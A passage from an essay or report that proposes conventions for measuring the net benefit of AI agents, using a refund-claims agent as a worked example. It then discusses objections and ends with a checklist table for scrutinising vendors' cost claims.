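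4. Include verification, correction, supervision and failed runs unless an upper limit shows that they are small against the net benefit. In the refund example the first three cost $7,200 a month, and omitting any of them favours the agent. That kind of truncation error doesn't average out. A small company may be unable to measure them all, in which case it should write "not measured" and leave the total incomplete.

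5. State how shared costs were divided, and show the result under one other reasonable rule. ISO's order of preference for allocation still leaves room for choice. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use (2026)* warns of a similar problem with clean electricity, which an AI provider could assign to selected products to make them look almost free of emissions. A company could load its supervisor's shared hours onto other agents in the same way. Showing two results makes the report longer, and a reader may not know which to prefer.

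6. Show who bears each cost. The refund department's saving includes none of the $450 that its agent costs customer service. Managers may resist a table that shows one department gaining at another's expense, and a company may not want to publish a list of outsiders it has harmed. The public version can group the departments together but should keep outsiders separate.

7. Report reliability with and without checking, next to the cost of each, so that nobody can pair the checked accuracy with the unchecked price. The agent's reliability alone is harder to establish, because somebody has to find out the right answers, including for mistakes that the checkers missed. A well-checked sample is enough.

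8. Publish a narrow, an organisational and a wide figure together. For the refund agent they are $14,500, $4,725 and $5,025, where the last adds customers' time and their benefit from quicker answers. The narrow figure allows comparison with studies that counted nothing else, and the gap between it and the others shows how much human work surrounds the agent. People will quote whichever figure suits them, so the report should name one as the headline.

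9. Date the result, name the model and measure again when the model changes. Companies can't repeat a full measurement every few months. A lighter test would run the new model on a fixed set of old claims and time a few dozen checks, and the company would repeat the full count only if either result moved noticeably.

A report on the refund agent that follows these conventions can be short:

> This result is for deciding whether to buy the agent. It covers 1,000 claims received in July 2026, which we followed until the end of September. The net benefit to the company is about $4,700 a month, or 27% of the cost of the clerks. It would be $14,500 if we counted only wages and the agent's fee, and about $5,000 if we also included the effects on customers. The agent decided 80% of claims correctly on its own. After checking, 97% of decisions were correct, compared with 98% for clerks. We spread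 the set-up cost over 24 months; spreading it over six would reduce the net benefit to about $200 a month. We divided one supervisor's time equally among four agents; dividing the shared part of that time according to each agent's requests for help would lower the net benefit by about $160 a month. We timed the checks, corrections and supervision, estimated the callbacks, and assumed that a wrong decision costs $100. The company would lose money on the agent if a wrong decision cost more than $570.

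A full report would add the model's name, the standard for a correct decision and a table of who pays.

### Objections to the conventions

Watching 140 recordings of five-minute checks takes about 12 hours, and labelling them might take three times as long, which would cost the refund company about $1,600. That is 3% of a year's net benefit, but it would be about a quarter for an agent that saves $500 a month. The effort spent on measurement should therefore depend on what is at stake, and a company can stop measuring once every plausible value leads to the same decision. LCA practitioners also complained about the cost of critical review. One answer was to bring reviewers in early, after the scope was set and again after data collection, so that they could keep assessors from collecting unnecessary data.

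Gaming is harder to prevent. Window manufacturers can choose favourable rules without breaking any, and vendors of agents could do the same by choosing a favourable set-up lifetime or running a pilot on easy claims. Companies can make this more difficult by setting the rules before they measure and assigning claims at random. Publishing hours, counts and prices separately, as GDPval does with its inputs, also helps because sceptical readers can then substitute their own values. But only an outsider with access to the records can catch a vendor that invents the hours.

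A third complaint is that wide boundaries produce false precision, since they add guesses to measurements. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives the example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading AI model. An estimate based on spending alone gives 13.4 tonnes of emissions. One based on the amount of text processed gives 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes, and one based on the provider's own data gives 3.2 to 4.5. The spending estimate looks the most precise, but it uses the crudest method and is roughly three to four times too high if the provider's data are right.

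The same applies to a saving of 97%, which looks exact because it leaves out everything that is hard to estimate. Labelling each input as measured, estimated or assumed, and rounding the total to match their precision, would fix this. It is also worth following the paper's recommendation to report training emissions on a separate line, because there is no agreed way to spread them over a model's lifetime. Set-up costs could have their own line for the same reason.

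Managers who want a single number can still have one, because the net benefit at the boundary of whoever is deciding remains the headline. The other figures show how much it would change with a different boundary. Double reporting of electricity shows the limits of this approach, however, since Google's paper on Gemini gives emissions by only one method, although its chip study gives both.

### A checklist for someone else's claim

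A claim that fails some of these tests may still be right. The Kitchen Loop compares $0.38 per merged code change with at least $600 for an engineer, but leaves out the hours people spend specifying and reviewing. At $100 an hour, the difference would pay for almost six of those hours on every change. The agents could therefore be much cheaper than engineers, even though the ratio between the two costs means little. When a claim omits people's time, the quickest test is often to work out how much time would cancel the saving.

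| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Which decision is the figure for? | It concerns a different decision from yours |
| What is one finished unit, and who accepted it? | The unit is a run, an hour, a token or a line of code |
| How would people have done the work otherwise, and how well? | The baseline is old, or comes from users' memories |
| Do both sides include the same kinds of cost? | Full salaries on one side, a subscription fee on the other |
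| How many hours went into instructing, checking and correcting? | The hours are missing, or zero without an explanation |
| What happened to the failed runs? | The average covers successes only |
| How did the authors spread set-up and shared supervision? | They give no lifetime or rule |
| Who else did extra work or bore a loss? | Only the agent's users answered the survey |
| How reliable is the agent alone, and after checking? | Checked accuracy appears beside the unchecked price |
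| How long did anyone look for late errors? | Counting stopped on the last day of the pilot |
| Which input would reverse the result? | There is one number and no range |
| Which model, which tasks and what date? | The model has since changed, or the tasks were hand-picked |
| Who measured it, and can you see the inputs? | The seller measured it and published only the total |
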